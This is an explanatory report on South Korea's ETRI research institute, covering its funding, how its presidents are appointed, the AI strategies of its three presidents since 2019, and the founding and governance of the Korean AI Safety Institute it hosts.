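# The presidents of ETRI since 2019: appointments, AI priorities and the AI Safety Institute

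## What ETRI is and how its president is chosen

The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) is South Korea's state research institute for electronics, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. It is based in Daejeon and since November 2024 has housed the AI Safety Institute, the national body that evaluates and researches the risks of AI. Kim Myung-joon, Bang Seung-chan and, from 20 May 2026, Bahk Sae-woong have led ETRI since 2019. Each started with limited freedom to act, because most of ETRI's money is tied to particular projects and the president is chosen by a board on which the government has considerable influence.

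### Origins, record and legal position

ETRI grew out of three institutes that the government founded in the last two days of 1976, one each for telecommunications, electrical equipment and semiconductors. *한국전자통신연구원 40년사*, ETRI's forty-year history, records that the telecommunications and electrical institutes merged in 1981, the semiconductor institute joined them in 1985, and ETRI took in an institute for software and supercomputing in 1998.

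ETRI's first big success was a digital telephone exchange called TDX. The project cost 24 billion won over five years, when the annual budget was 2.9 billion, and by 1986 it had made South Korea the tenth country able to build such an exchange itself. ETRI then led a joint memory-chip project with the semiconductor arms of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, and it counts their 64-megabit chip of 1992 as a world first. In 1991 it also took a risk on CDMA, an unproven method for letting many mobile phones share the same frequencies, which came from Qualcomm, then a small American firm. Commercial CDMA service began in 1996.

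For its fiftieth anniversary, ETRI (2026) estimated the economic effect of all its technology at 494 trillion won in today's money. The total is rough because, for its twelve best-known technologies, ETRI took market sales, credited 35.4% of them to research and development, and then asked experts how much of that share was due to ETRI. The proportions are more informative. ETRI's reputation rests on telephones and memory chips, and the mobile phone technology CDMA accounts for about 132 trillion won. Speech recognition and translation, the item closest to AI among the twelve, accounts for 2.3 trillion.

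ETRI is a separate legal entity, not a department of a ministry. It falls under a 2004 Act on government-funded research institutes in science and technology. *기관 관련 주요 법령*, a compilation of laws by KITECH, a sister institute for industrial technology, reproduces the Act and its Enforcement Decree as they stood in spring 2013. Article 10 guarantees the institutes independence in research and management. Article 19 puts them under the guidance of a research council, and Article 29 makes the science minister the supervisor of both councils and institutes. There were two such councils in 2013, but since 2014 there has been one, the National Research Council of Science and Technology (NST). The ministry above it is now the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry).

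### Where the money comes from

Under the project-based system, which the government is now abolishing, an institute receives only part of its budget as a direct grant. It has to win the rest by competing with other research bodies for projects that ministries and agencies announce. The winner of a project gets money for the research and for part of the wages of the researchers who do it.

ETRI relied on contracts more than any of its sister institutes. According to a fact sheet from the NST (in Korean, 국가과학기술연구회), ETRI had a budget of 612.8 billion won in 2024, about $440 million, of which 101.6 billion won, or 16.6%, was direct grant. That was the lowest share among the 23 bodies on the NST's list, which averaged 38.7%. ETRI also had the largest staff on the list, with 2,265 regular employees at the end of 2023, 1,980 of them researchers. Much of the remaining money also came from the state,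 as payment for commissioned work. *박세웅 ETRI 원장 “AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환”* (송, 2026), an Electronic Times article, describes the old structure as dependent on government contract research.

To move a tenth of ETRI's budget, some 61 billion won, into a field that no sponsor would fund, a new president would have to use 60% of the direct grant. At the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), where the grant covers just over half of the budget, moving a tenth would take 19% of the grant. ETRI's grant is hardly spare money, since it comes to about 45 million won ($32,000) per regular employee before laboratory costs.

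Wages probably make the constraint tighter than these percentages suggest. If an engineer draws half a salary from a three-year contract on mobile networks, the president can move the engineer to an AI laboratory, but ETRI still owes the sponsor the work on networks and must find that half of the salary elsewhere.

A president can still pursue different contracts, and over several years the mix can change a lot if ministries are willing to fund the work the president wants to do. But a shift in ETRI's research under a new president is weak evidence of that president's influence, since the ministries may have changed what they commission.

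A president has more say over the organisation. The 2024 articles of incorporation (*정관*) of the Korea Railroad Research Institute (KRRI), another NST institute, give a fair idea of the powers, though ETRI's own articles may differ in detail. Under KRRI's articles, the president hires and dismisses staff and can change the institute's structure, reporting the change to the NST's board. The NST must approve the annual plan, the budget and the president's goals for the term, and it also makes the rules for setting up affiliated institutes.

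ETRI has one such affiliate, the National Security Research Institute. When ETRI chose a new head for it in November 2026, Bahk was to hand over the letter of appointment, as 안 (2026) reported in *ETRI, 국가보안기술연구소장에 임정석 책임연구원*. ETRI lists the AI Safety Institute, by contrast, among its own laboratories and divisions.

### From open call to board vote

The 2013 text of the Act and Decree describes the appointment process in the most detail, and later documents show that the core of that process remains in place. Under Article 12 of the Act, the chair of the council (now the NST) must begin by either advertising the post or asking a recommendation committee for names. Under Article 6 of the Decree, the chair chooses between the two after hearing from the ministries concerned.

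The NST's *한국과학기술연구원(KIST) 원장 초빙* (2019), an advertisement for a president of KIST, shows how an open call works in practice. Applicants had three weeks, from 16 December 2019 to 6 January 2020. They had to send up to five pages on their career and achievements, up to five on how they would run and reform the institute, and a list of their research. The NST wanted a strong research record, knowledge of management and an international outlook. KIST's articles bar its president from joining a political party or doing other work for profit.

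A committee of seven then screens the applicants. Five are members of the council's board, including the chair and two vice-ministers who sit on the board by virtue of their office. The board picks the other two from industry, research or universities. If the chair prefers to use a recommendation committee, it has the same make-up under Article 7 of the Decree. The Decree doesn't set the length of the shortlist and leaves such details to the council's own articles. But it lets the council skip the screening when three or fewer people apply, which suggests a shortlist of about three.

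Next the full board votes. Under Article 24 of the Act, a candidate needs a majority of all sitting directors, not just those present, which is a stricter requirement than for routine business. On a board at the 2013 maximum of fifteen, that means eight votes. The chair then appoints the president under Article 12. Neither that article nor the version in KRRI's articles in 2024 includes a separate step for the minister to approve the choice.

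The board was still deciding this way in 2026. It chose three institute presidents on 21 September, according to 박 (2026) in ZDNet Korea's *KBSI·생기원·에너지연 신임 원장에 박성균·손웅희·정학근 박사*. It filled two vacant posts a week later, according to *원자력연 원장에 정우식 교수···전기연 원장에 강상희 교수 선임* (2026) in the business daily 이데일리.

A president's term lasts three years under Article 12. KRRI's articles allow reappointment and set no performance threshold for it, so the decision appears to be left to the board's judgement. A president can be dismissed for a bad evaluation, or for misconduct or unfitness if the NST chair or the supervising ministry requests removal. Dismissal also requires a board vote.

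If a president's term ends before the NST has found a successor, the outgoing president stays on. KRRI added that rule to its articles in 2021. The next most senior official takes over only if the post becomes vacant, for example through a resignation, or if the president cannot do the job.

Other rules have changed too. The Act as listed for October 2023 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2023) includes Article 12-2, which is absent from the 2013 text and restricts sitting directors from applying or being recommended for a presidency. New presidents also seem to have more time to submit their goals for the term. The KIST advertisement allowed two months, and KRRI's articles now allow six.

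In January 2024 the government removed the institutes from its list of public institutions, and the science ministry later issued its own operating rules for them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Research Institutes Hire World-Renowned Scholars as 'National Special Research Fellows'*. The same newspaper's *Removing Physical Barriers in Research Institutes... Creating a Dynamic Convergence Research Ecosystem* reports that the follow-up measures of June 2024 included evaluations every two years instead of every three.

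### How much say the government has

Although no minister signs off on the appointment, the government still has influence over it because it has already chosen most of the people who vote. The president of Korea appoints the NST chair on the science minister's recommendation, from names put forward by a committee of NST directors and institute heads. The institute heads therefore help choose the person who will appoint their successors. Under the 2013 text, four vice-ministers sat on each council's board by right. The minister appointed the other directors from nominees of industry, research bodies and universities, and the board had to approve them first, which limited the minister's choice somewhat. Still, everyone with a vote on an institute's president either held government office or had been appointed by the minister or the president of Korea.

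Under Article 15 of the Decree, the minister could replace one of the regular vice-ministers, for a single appointment vote, with a senior official from a ministry that had a strong interest in the institute.

The current rules bar party members from chairing the NST, but not recent former members. The NST's July call for candidates (2024) excluded anyone who belonged to a party on the date of appointment. The post went to Kim Young-sik, who had represented the then-ruling People Power Party in the National Assembly until earlier that year. His three-year term began on 4 November 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former People Power Party Lawmaker Kim Young-sik Appointed Chairman* (2024). He is a mechanical engineer with a doctorate from Pennsylvania State University and had run a national university for four years, so the appointment was not purely political. Kim's appointment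 shows how close the chair can be to the government of the day, but not whether that closeness ever decided who became ETRI's president.

The NST justifies open competition on grounds of merit. In its KIST advertisement, it seeks a chief executive with the expertise to produce excellent research and the leadership to reform the institute's management. The procedure has some strengths by that standard, since outsiders can apply, the criteria are public, and a minister who wants a particular candidate still needs the support of a majority of the board.

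In April 2024 the National Public Research Labor Union complained that the government was either failing to appoint institute heads on time or refusing to let them serve again, and demanded that employees have a say, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Post-General Election' Major Personnel Changes Expected in Science and Technology*. The newspaper noted that heads appointed under South Korea's previous president, Moon Jae-in, were being replaced at a faster pace. The charge about reappointments is hard to test, because a board with full discretion can turn down a sitting head for good reasons or political ones, and the result looks the same. The union has a point about employees under the rules as they stood in 2013, which reserved no place for staff on the screening committee.

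Installing a new institute head took an average of 154 days between 2019 and 2023, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Leadership vacancies hamper Korea’s research initiatives* (July 2024), which drew on NST data. ETRI's figure was 258 days. The Korea Basic Science Institute's was 376 days, and the newspaper blames that gap for a 13-month delay to a trillion-won particle accelerator. The vacancy may not fully explain the delay, since large accelerators fall behind schedule for many reasons.

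The succession at KIST was about eight months late. The term of its president, Yoon Seok-jin, ended in July 2023, and the NST's board named Oh Sang-rok, a robotics researcher who had been at KIST since 1988, on 26 March 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dr. Oh Sang-rok, Robotics Expert, Appointed as New Director of KIST*. If KIST had the same carry-over rule as KRRI, Yoon remained in charge throughout and the post was never vacant. But a president whose term has expired and who could be replaced any week is in a poor position to start a five-year programme or reorganise laboratories.

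The NST was also late in replacing its own chair. It advertised the job two days before the previous chair's term ended on 25 July 2024, and the new chair, Kim Young-sik, started more than three months after the term ended.

At ETRI, each of the three presidents since 2019 took office under a different president of Korea.

| ETRI president | In office | President of Korea at the time of appointment |
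| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim Myung-joon | 2019 to 2022 | Moon Jae-in |
| Bang Seung-chan | 2022 to 2026 | Yoon Suk-yeol |
| Bahk Sae-woong | since 20 May 2026 | Lee Jae-myung |

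## Kim Myung-joon, 2019 to 2022: ETRI as a national AI research institute

Kim Myung-joon took office on 1 April 2019 for a three-year term, under the NST procedure described above. He is a different person from Kim Myung-joo, the information security professor who became the first director of the AI Safety Institute (Asia Economy, *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*).

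According to ETRI (2019), Kim promised in the inaugural speech to turn ETRI "through digitalization into a global research institute" that would create new concepts and not rest on its industrial-era achievements. ETRI's notice doesn't cover Kim's earlier career or the NST board's vote. Four days later, at ETRI's 43rd anniversary, Kim told the staff that the Fourth Industrial Revolution gave them heavy responsibilities. The term is the usual Korean label for the spread of AI, data and networks through the economy.

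The remarks that ETRI published from the two events do not mention AI by name. On 11 April, ETRI (2019) still presented itself in slides as an "ICT Innovator" leading the Fourth Industrial Revolution, though the slides have a 2018 copyright date and may have been old.

### The plan of summer 2019

By August, ETRI (2019) had announced a management plan for the next three years under the vision "National AI Research Institute - Making a Better Tomorrow". The institute created the post of vice president and reorganised itself into four research laboratories, an AI Research Laboratory and three divisions. The plan's two broad aims were to develop technology that overcomes human limits of time, space and intelligence, and to work on everyday problems for the public good.

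The Korean wording is broader than the English. ETRI's introduction to its AI strategy (2020) gives the vision as a comprehensive research institute that leads "national intelligentisation" (국가지능화), meaning the use of AI across industry, government and daily life. Engineers working on mobile networks or broadcasting fit much more obviously into such an institute than into a "National AI Research Institute". Given ETRI's history and contracts, the broader wording was probably the only workable one.

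이승민 (2019), an ETRI policy researcher, argued for the word "national" in *왜 '국가' 지능화인가?*, saying that the state should take the lead in AI because growth led by private companies was reaching its limits and the free-trade order was weakening. The report has a disclaimer that these are the author's own opinions, so it is evidence of a debate inside ETRI rather than of Kim's reasoning.

The new AI Research Laboratory combined hardware and software. Choi and Yeon (2020), in *ETRI AI Strategy #2*, thank two of its divisions, which worked on high-performance computing and intelligent semiconductors. A third unit, the integrated intelligence section, worked on AI systems that combine several abilities. Quantum computing, which Choi and Yeon also count as part of ETRI's AI strategy, was in a different laboratory. Before the change, at least one of ETRI's main laboratories was named after telecommunications,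 the Hyper-connected Communication Research Laboratory. That laboratory's low-latency 5G technology won ETRI's award for best technology of the year in the week Kim took office.

Because teams that move keep their contracts, the new structure is better evidence of Kim's priorities than of a change in the research.

### Ahead of the national strategy, but not of the policy

ETRI published its plan under Kim at least two months before the government announced its own AI initiative. President Moon Jae-in announced that initiative on 28 October 2019 and promised a full strategy by the end of the year, and the cabinet's strategy, the government's main AI document, followed in December, according to the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

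But Moon's speech also shows that the government had already chosen data, networks and AI as three priority industries, and had adopted an AI research strategy in 2018. For 2020 it set aside 1.7 trillion won for the three industries, 50% more than the year before. Anyone who took over ETRI in spring 2019 could see that contracts would be in these fields. Kim decided to make AI the identity of the whole institute, which suited the ministries well and which none of them had to order.

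In February 2020, ETRI set up a task force to write an "AI execution strategy". In introducing the strategy, ETRI stated that its purpose was to put the national strategy into practice. The government had grouped its 100 tasks under three headings: competitiveness in AI, wide use of AI, and living in harmony with it. ETRI adopted three similar goals: better technology for AI services, an environment in which Korean companies could grow alongside ETRI, and the spread of AI that people can trust.

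Seven strategies served these goals. The first three covered core AI methods, chips and computers, and the combination of AI with networks and media. The fourth and fifth covered open platforms and training. The sixth covered custom AI for industry and public bodies, and the seventh covered preventing harm from AI. ETRI published a paper on each in December 2020.

### What ETRI delivered, and who had started it

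Kim inherited Exobrain, ETRI's best-known AI system in these years, which answers questions in Korean. On 18 November 2016 it beat four human champions in a television quiz, scoring 510 of 600 points, according to ETRI's *Virtual Interview with Exobrain, Korea's AI System that Beat Human Quiz Champions* (2019). A year later, ETRI opened the technology to outside developers through an API. By August 2018, 473 institutions had applied to use the API and it had handled 31 million requests.

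Work on Exobrain continued under Kim. By late 2020 it could detect with 85.03% accuracy whether two Korean sentences meant the same thing, which ETRI considered the best result for Korean. By 2022, researchers were using KorBERT, ETRI's own Korean language model, as the basis for a system to assess the mental state of disaster victims.

In December 2021 ETRI (2021) presented KOKOA, an app in which foreigners practise Korean by talking to an AI that also grades their pronunciation. ETRI said it had helped more than 10,000 learners and passed the underlying technology to makers of language courses. The app appeared during Kim's term but probably built on earlier work, because ETRI already had a system called Genie Tutor in 2018.

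*ETRI AI Strategy #4* (Kim, Hong and Yeon, 2020) reports that ETRI had released 30 pieces of AI software for language, speech, vision and dialogue, and that developers had used them 32 million times between 2017 and September 2020. (Neither this Kim nor the one who co-wrote the seventh paper is the president.) Companies made up 37% of the users, universities 34% and individuals 24%. But ETRI had already reported 31 million requests by August 2018. If the two figures are comparable, use nearly stopped during Kim's first year and a half. More likely, ETRI counted different things on the two occasions. Either way, the 32 million can't serve as a measure of what Kim achieved.

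ETRI's open-source centre, which helps researchers publish their code and comply with other people's licences, also dates from 2017. Under Kim, ETRI added specialist open-source advisers in 2020 and published BeeAI, a framework for building AI applications in fields such as farming, manufacturing and medicine. Kim, Hong and Yeon write that the project-based system held this work back. Institutes that depend on it win projects by showing that nobody else is doing the same thing, and evaluators then count technology transfers and licence income, so researchers who give code away do worse on those measures. ETRI's president could encourage openness but had no power to change how ministries scored projects.

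Chips were ETRI's other main AI result. In April 2020, a year after Kim took office, the science ministry announced AB9, an AI processor that ETRI had developed with SK Telecom, a mobile operator. Sbeglia Nin (2020), in *SK Telecom, ETRI develop ultra-low-power AI semiconductor*, quotes the head of ETRI's processor group, Kwon Young-su, as expecting a tenfold gain in electrical efficiency in data centres. SK Telecom had yet to test the chip in its own data centres. ETRI had finished an earlier AI processor, Aldebaran, in 2017. Work on AB9 probably also began before Kim took office, since a new chip usually takes several years to develop.

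Choi and Yeon describe further plans made under Kim for a server chip with four Aldebaran cores, chips that do calculations inside the memory to avoid moving data, and "neuromorphic" chips modelled on the brain. They call the server chip "petaflops-class" but give its speed as 40 teraflops, which is one twenty-fifth of a petaflops. They also put Nvidia's share of the AI accelerators in the four largest cloud services at 97%, which suggests that a Korean chip would have difficulty finding customers.

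The clearest example of a large AI project that began under Kim is a study of AI that improves itself and combines several abilities. ETRI's *Core Technology Research for Self-Improving Integrated Artificial Intelligence System* (2021) gives a start date of 1 January 2020, a planned length of six years and a budget of 47.1 billion won. (The Korean title is closer to "autonomously growing" than "self-improving".) The AI Research Laboratory ran the project.

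All of the money came from ETRI's direct grant and none from private partners. The project's funding was about 9.5 billion won a year for the first three years, equivalent to about 9% of ETRI's 2024 grant. *ETRI AI Strategy #1* (2020) sets out the wider programme of basic research. It starts from the weaknesses of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and proposes to develop methods to succeed it, along with ways for people and AI to work together.

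An organised training programme was also new. *ETRI AI Strategy #5* (2020) proposes an AI Academy to raise the level of research, an AI Business School for engineers in regional industries, and AI Literacy courses for the public. ETRI meant the academy first for its own staff and then for outsiders. Most of the institute's some 2,000 researchers had not been hired to work on AI, so retraining them was arguably the most practical way to achieve the new vision.

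Kim inherited a strong position in standards, mostly outside AI. In 2019 ETRI counted 828 patents tied to international standards, chiefly in video compression, broadcasting and 5G. Its work on AI standards began in 2018 and grew, covering machine learning in the cloud, the quality of training data and the testing of AI systems. In 2022 ETRI researcher Kangchan Lee became the first chair of a group that coordinates machine-learning standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, according to ETRI's *VR Vocational Training for the Disabled*, a news page that covers several projects.

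### AI ethics and safety under Kim

The last of the seven strategies was to prevent harm from AI. ETRI's fullest statement on the subject during Kim Myung-joon's term is Kim, Choi and Yeon (2020), in *ETRI AI Strategy #7*. They worry about faked videos, disinformation, AI-assisted cyberattacks, discrimination and loss of privacy. Their examples of discrimination are an Amazon recruitment system that disadvantaged women and an American tool for predicting reoffending that rated black defendants as higher risks.

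ETRI planned three lines of work in response. The first, "AI Guardian", was to detect fake news, cloned voices and deepfakes, and ETRI aimed for it to spot deepfakes at least 20% better than people do. The second was security, where ETRI's existing results included a virus scanner that caught 98.6% of new malware with 1.27% false alarms, and methods for computing on data while it stays encrypted. The third was a charter for ethical AI development, which ETRI would distribute to developers in Korea and abroad, together with standards for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy.

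Most of this is about using AI against bad actors, and much of it continued what ETRI's language, media and security researchers were already doing. The charter and the standards are closest to what people now call AI safety, and they get one paragraph in the paper's account of planned work. Kim, Choi and Yeon don't discuss the possibility that people could lose control of an advanced system, or propose testing powerful models for dangerous abilities. Few research institutes anywhere had such plans in 2020, so the omission isn't surprising. It is still odd alongside a six-year project on self-improving AI, even if "self-improving" there may have meant little more than learning with less human help.

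The science ministry, not ETRI, led the country's policy on trust in AI. In May 2021, after the scandal over a chatbot named Iruda, the ministry presented a strategy for trustworthy AI that relied mainly on voluntary action by companies, as Asia Economy's *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'* reports. That November, bodies other than ETRI, including the Korea Information and Communication Technology Association, held the public seminar on the strategy's ethics checklist and developers' guidebook, according to Asia Economy's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*.

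Kim's personal role in bringing ethics and trust into ETRI's work is hard to determine. Kim was responsible for a strategy that included both, but the plan ETRI announced in 2019 included neither, and ETRI added them to its programme only after the government had made "people-centered" AI part of national policy. At the anniversary in April 2019, Kim asked staff to attend to "safety and convenience issues", but this almost certainly referred to public safety in daily life.

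### The end of the term

Kim's three-year term ended on 31 March 2022, three weeks after Yoon Suk-yeol won South Korea's presidential election. The board appointed Kim's successor, Bang Seung-chan, after Yoon took office on 10 May. Bang probably took over well after that. Maeil Business Newspaper reported that ETRI took 258 days to install a new head, which would mean mid-December if the newspaper counted from the end of Kim's term. If ETRI had the same carry-over rule as the railroad institute, Kim would have stayed on until then.

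The change of government is the most natural explanation for the delay, since a new president of Korea normally replaces the vice-ministers on the NST's board. But this explains a delay into early summer better than one into December, and long delays were common at other institutes too.

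## Bang Seung-chan, 2022 to 2026, and the decision to place the AI Safety Institute at ETRI

Bang Seung-chan took over from Kim Myung-joon late in 2022, probably in mid-December. In *Technology Pioneer*, the welcome message on ETRI's English website, Bang listed the priority fields: 5G and 6G networks, AI and software, chips for AI and other systems, the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), cybersecurity, supercomputers and quantum computers, and materials and devices. The message doesn't cover Bang's earlier career. It is undated, but its mention of the metaverse, which was fashionable in the early 2020s, suggests that it dates from early in the term.

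Kim had made AI the identity of the whole institute. Bang's message lists AI as one of seven fields, after mobile networks, and does not list AI safety. Bang gave much the same argument for all seven, that South Korea needed its own basic technologies while countries competed for technological dominance.

ETRI's laboratories shifted towards AI, at least in name. An older telephone list on ETRI's website has one AI Research Laboratory, alongside laboratories for telecommunications and media, "intelligent convergence" and "ICT creative" research. A newer list has two AI laboratories, one for AI Computing and one for AI Creative research. It also has a metaverse laboratory, which closely fits Bang's priorities, so Bang probably ordered the reorganisation. But the AI Creative laboratory may be largely the old ICT Creative one under a new name, so a second AI laboratory needn't mean twice as much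 AI research.

Late in Bang's term, ETRI began to help build a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to their own uses. According to ETRI's webzine, the work started in August 2025 as part of a consortium led by the company NC AI. The science ministry had picked five such teams through a competition it designed, and ETRI was the only government-funded research institute to win a place as a developer. ETRI's decision to enter the competition later complicated its position as host of the AI Safety Institute.

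### From a summit speech to a host in one day

The plan for a safety institute came from the president's office. On 9 April 2024, at a meeting chaired by President Yoon Suk-yeol, the government presented an "AI-Semiconductor Initiative" with nine technology projects and AI safety as one of its main concerns. Yoon announced the institute on the evening of 21 May, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea hosted with Britain. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) praised the British and American safety institutes and promised a Korean one as a "node of the global network", but did not mention ETRI.

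According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*, an official in Yoon's office said the government was still discussing how to pay for the AI Safety Institute and "where and how to set it up". The official expected a national research institution that would work with universities and the safety centres of companies such as SK, Samsung and Naver.

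On 22 May, Science Minister Lee Jong-ho told a press briefing that the institute would open at ETRI. Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) quotes Lee on the public's anxiety about AI, but not on why ETRI was the right place. It seems likely that the ministry had already chosen ETRI the day before, and that the official in Yoon's office either didn't know or left the announcement to Lee.

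The public record contains no official reason for the choice, no list of other hosts the government considered, and no sign that Bang or anyone else at ETRI asked for the role before 22 May. ETRI was a natural candidate because it had the largest staff of the NST's institutes and a long record in AI, but there were others, such as the Korea Information and Communication Technology Association, which had helped to run the 2021 seminar on the government's trustworthy-AI guidelines.

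To plan the institute's work, the government sent people to Britain, the United States and Japan to study the institutes there, then had an advisory committee and a preparatory committee work out its aims, functions and operations. The ministry shared the result with a government strategy committee on 18 October, as The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reports. The institute would have three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, and would aim to be the leading centre for AI safety in the Asia-Pacific region.

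### Bang's search for a director

Five weeks after Lee's announcement, Bang spoke publicly about AI risk and the institute. In a keynote at a conference on 26 and 27 June 2024, he described "an increasing observation that AI will surpass humans within five years", reporting a view that was gaining ground rather than making his own forecast. The newspaper that covered the speech interpreted it as an argument for starting research on controlling AI as soon as possible. At a press conference on the 27th, Bang argued that the risks of generative AI were growing along with its abilities, and that safety required both voluntary efforts by companies and government involvement.

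Bang then named a possible director, Ha Jung-woo, who ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company. Ha was "also a candidate", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. It is unclear whether Ha had applied or had agreed to let Bang mention the idea.

Limits on pay would previously have kept a state institute from hiring an executive like Ha. On 26 June, the day before the press conference, the government had effectively removed those limits. It allowed government-funded research institutes to fund salaries from technology royalties, the fees companies pay to use an institute's patents and other inventions.

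ETRI gained more from this than any other institute. It had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, or about 34 billion won a year. The three-year total was almost exactly as much as its direct grant for 2024. Naver's chief executive received 600 million won in 2023 before bonuses, twice the salary of the head of the Institute for Basic Science, one of the best-paid institute heads in the country. Paying one director 600 million won would have cost ETRI less than 2% of a year's royalties.

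Good pay for a whole institute would have been harder to fund. Paying thirty people 200 million won each, a salary that the British institute reportedly paid, would have cost 6 billion won a year, or about 18% of the royalties. It would probably have taken a higher share of what ETRI could keep, since institutes normally owe part of such income to the inventors. ETRI would also have been spending money earned largely by its telecommunications and video engineers on people who did other work.

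Bang thought the post would attract top candidates in any case, because the institute was the only one of its kind in the country and its work was of national importance. These remarks are the best evidence that Bang had a personal role in the institute's creation. They show that he expected to help choose the director and was willing to use the new rules to do it. He made the remarks after the government had decided to create the institute and put it at ETRI.

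### The first director and the opening

The science ministry announced on 12 November 2024 that Kim Myung-joo, the information security professor, would be the institute's first director. The three-year term runs to 11 November 2027. According to Asia Economy, Kim had led a research centre on responsible AI, headed the International AI Ethics Association and chaired a policy forum on the same subject. Kim trained as a computer engineer and specialised in the ethics and reliability of AI, while Ha ran an AI centre at a large company.

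The reason the choice moved from a candidate like Ha to one like Kim is not public. Ha may have declined or never applied, or the ministry may have preferred someone with experience of international discussions, which Kim had through the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-linked expert group. Kim's salary is not public either, so it is unclear whether ETRI used its royalties to pay it.

Within about a week, Kim was in San Francisco for the launch of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten members included the European Union. The Korean institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul and far from ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and other organizations formed a consortium around it. Kim assured companies that the institute would work with them and not regulate them.

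The institute was very small at first, while its British counterpart had about 130 staff. The October plan had provided for ten ETRI employees and some staff on loan from elsewhere, and about 20 new people from 2025. On opening day, The Asia Business Daily reported that the institute had eight staff on secondment from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January and about 30 eventually.

The newspaper's accounts of the October plan and of the opening give no budget for the institute. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports data that Lee Ju-hee, a member of the National Assembly, obtained from the science ministry. For 2027, the ministry planned to spend less than 30 billion won of a total budget of 9.4 trillion on AI safety and trust, and more than 6 trillion on AI performance and infrastructure. If the institute's money comes from the safety line, its budget for that year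 would be below 30 billion won.

### Who controls the institute

On paper the institute is simply one of ETRI's units, but in practice the control is divided.

The government took the lead in choosing the director. It reported in October 2024 that recruitment was under way, and the ministry announced the result. By contrast, ETRI itself announced the new head of the National Security Research Institute in 2026. The ministry's announcement doesn't show who signed Kim's contract or could dismiss Kim, but it would be odd for a ministry to announce the appointment of an ordinary laboratory head. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*, an interview with Kim from January 2025, also says the institute was set up under the ministry's leadership.

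The Korea AI Safety Institute hires through ETRI. *AISI Career*, its page for job seekers, describes the people the institute wants, including experts in testing language models and in safety-critical fields such as nuclear power and healthcare. The page directs applicants to ETRI's recruitment site for vacancies. ETRI's pay scales and procedures therefore probably apply, though Kim may well choose the people.

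It is less clear who controls the institute's money. Because ETRI is the legal entity, the funds presumably pass through its accounts, but Kim asked the government for a sealed test facility in 2026. The institute can also make agreements under its own name, as it did with OpenAI in June 2026. *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026) reports that the agreement was signed at ETRI's Seoul office and built on an earlier one between OpenAI and the science ministry.

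The AI Basic Act strengthened the ministry's position. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened. In its release on the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) included the institute among the bodies that would promote AI under the new law. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so the institute operated for almost fourteen months without that law in force.

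Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act covers the AI Safety Institute. According to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the law "establishes" a safety institute. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* specifies that the science minister is to establish, designate or operate the bodies the Act provides for, including a safety institute that analyses risks and cooperates with others. The OECD describes the institute's purpose under the Act as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI.

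In these accounts, the minister has authority over the institute and the president of ETRI has none, even though ETRI hosts it. If the Stimson Center's summary is right, the minister could probably move the institute to another host, or make it a separate body, without asking the National Assembly to change the law. Nothing suggests that any minister has planned to do either.

### An established host or a separate body

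Speed was the strongest practical reason for using ETRI. The institute was able to open six months after Lee named the host because ETRI already had a legal identity, a payroll and engineers to lend. Creating a separate institute would probably have required legislation first, and the AI Basic Act didn't take effect until 2026.

ETRI also had relevant experience. When the government chose a host, ETRI researchers were already working on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international standard for testing AI systems that took them more than five years and that ETRI later presented as the first of its kind. *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (정, 2024), by an ETRI policy researcher, compared Korean and foreign experts' views on how companies should handle artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. It covered practices such as pausing the training of dangerous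 models, containing them, and testing for dangerous abilities. ETRI's 2020 strategy had proposed none of these practices. The report gives its author's own opinions, so it shows that ETRI had some expertise, but not that its leaders had adopted a position.

The United States and Japan had also placed their AI safety institutes inside existing public bodies. *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (유, 노 et al., 2024), a report from the state-run Software Policy & Research Institute, compared the foreign institutes in September 2024, four months after Lee's announcement. The American institute was inside NIST, the national standards agency, which had already published a framework for managing AI risks. Japan's was inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which ran a security centre and certified the security of IT products. A group of ministries coordinated by the Cabinet Office set the Japanese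 institute's direction, and the agency's own teams did the work.

Britain instead built its institute inside the science and technology department and modelled it on a start-up. The research team reported directly to the minister. By early 2024 it had about 100 people, including about 30 technical experts, with priority access to leading companies' models and to a publicly funded computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

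That comparison is also the usual argument for a separate body in Korea. When the institute opened, The Asia Business Daily connected its shortage of staff to its status as an ETRI affiliate. The complaint is plausible because an ETRI unit has to fit into the pay and staffing of a much larger organisation. But the new royalty rules had loosened the limit on pay five months earlier, and if the ministry had wanted 130 people at Pangyo, it could have paid ETRI to hire them. The institute's size seems to be more the result of a funding decision than of its placement within ETRI.

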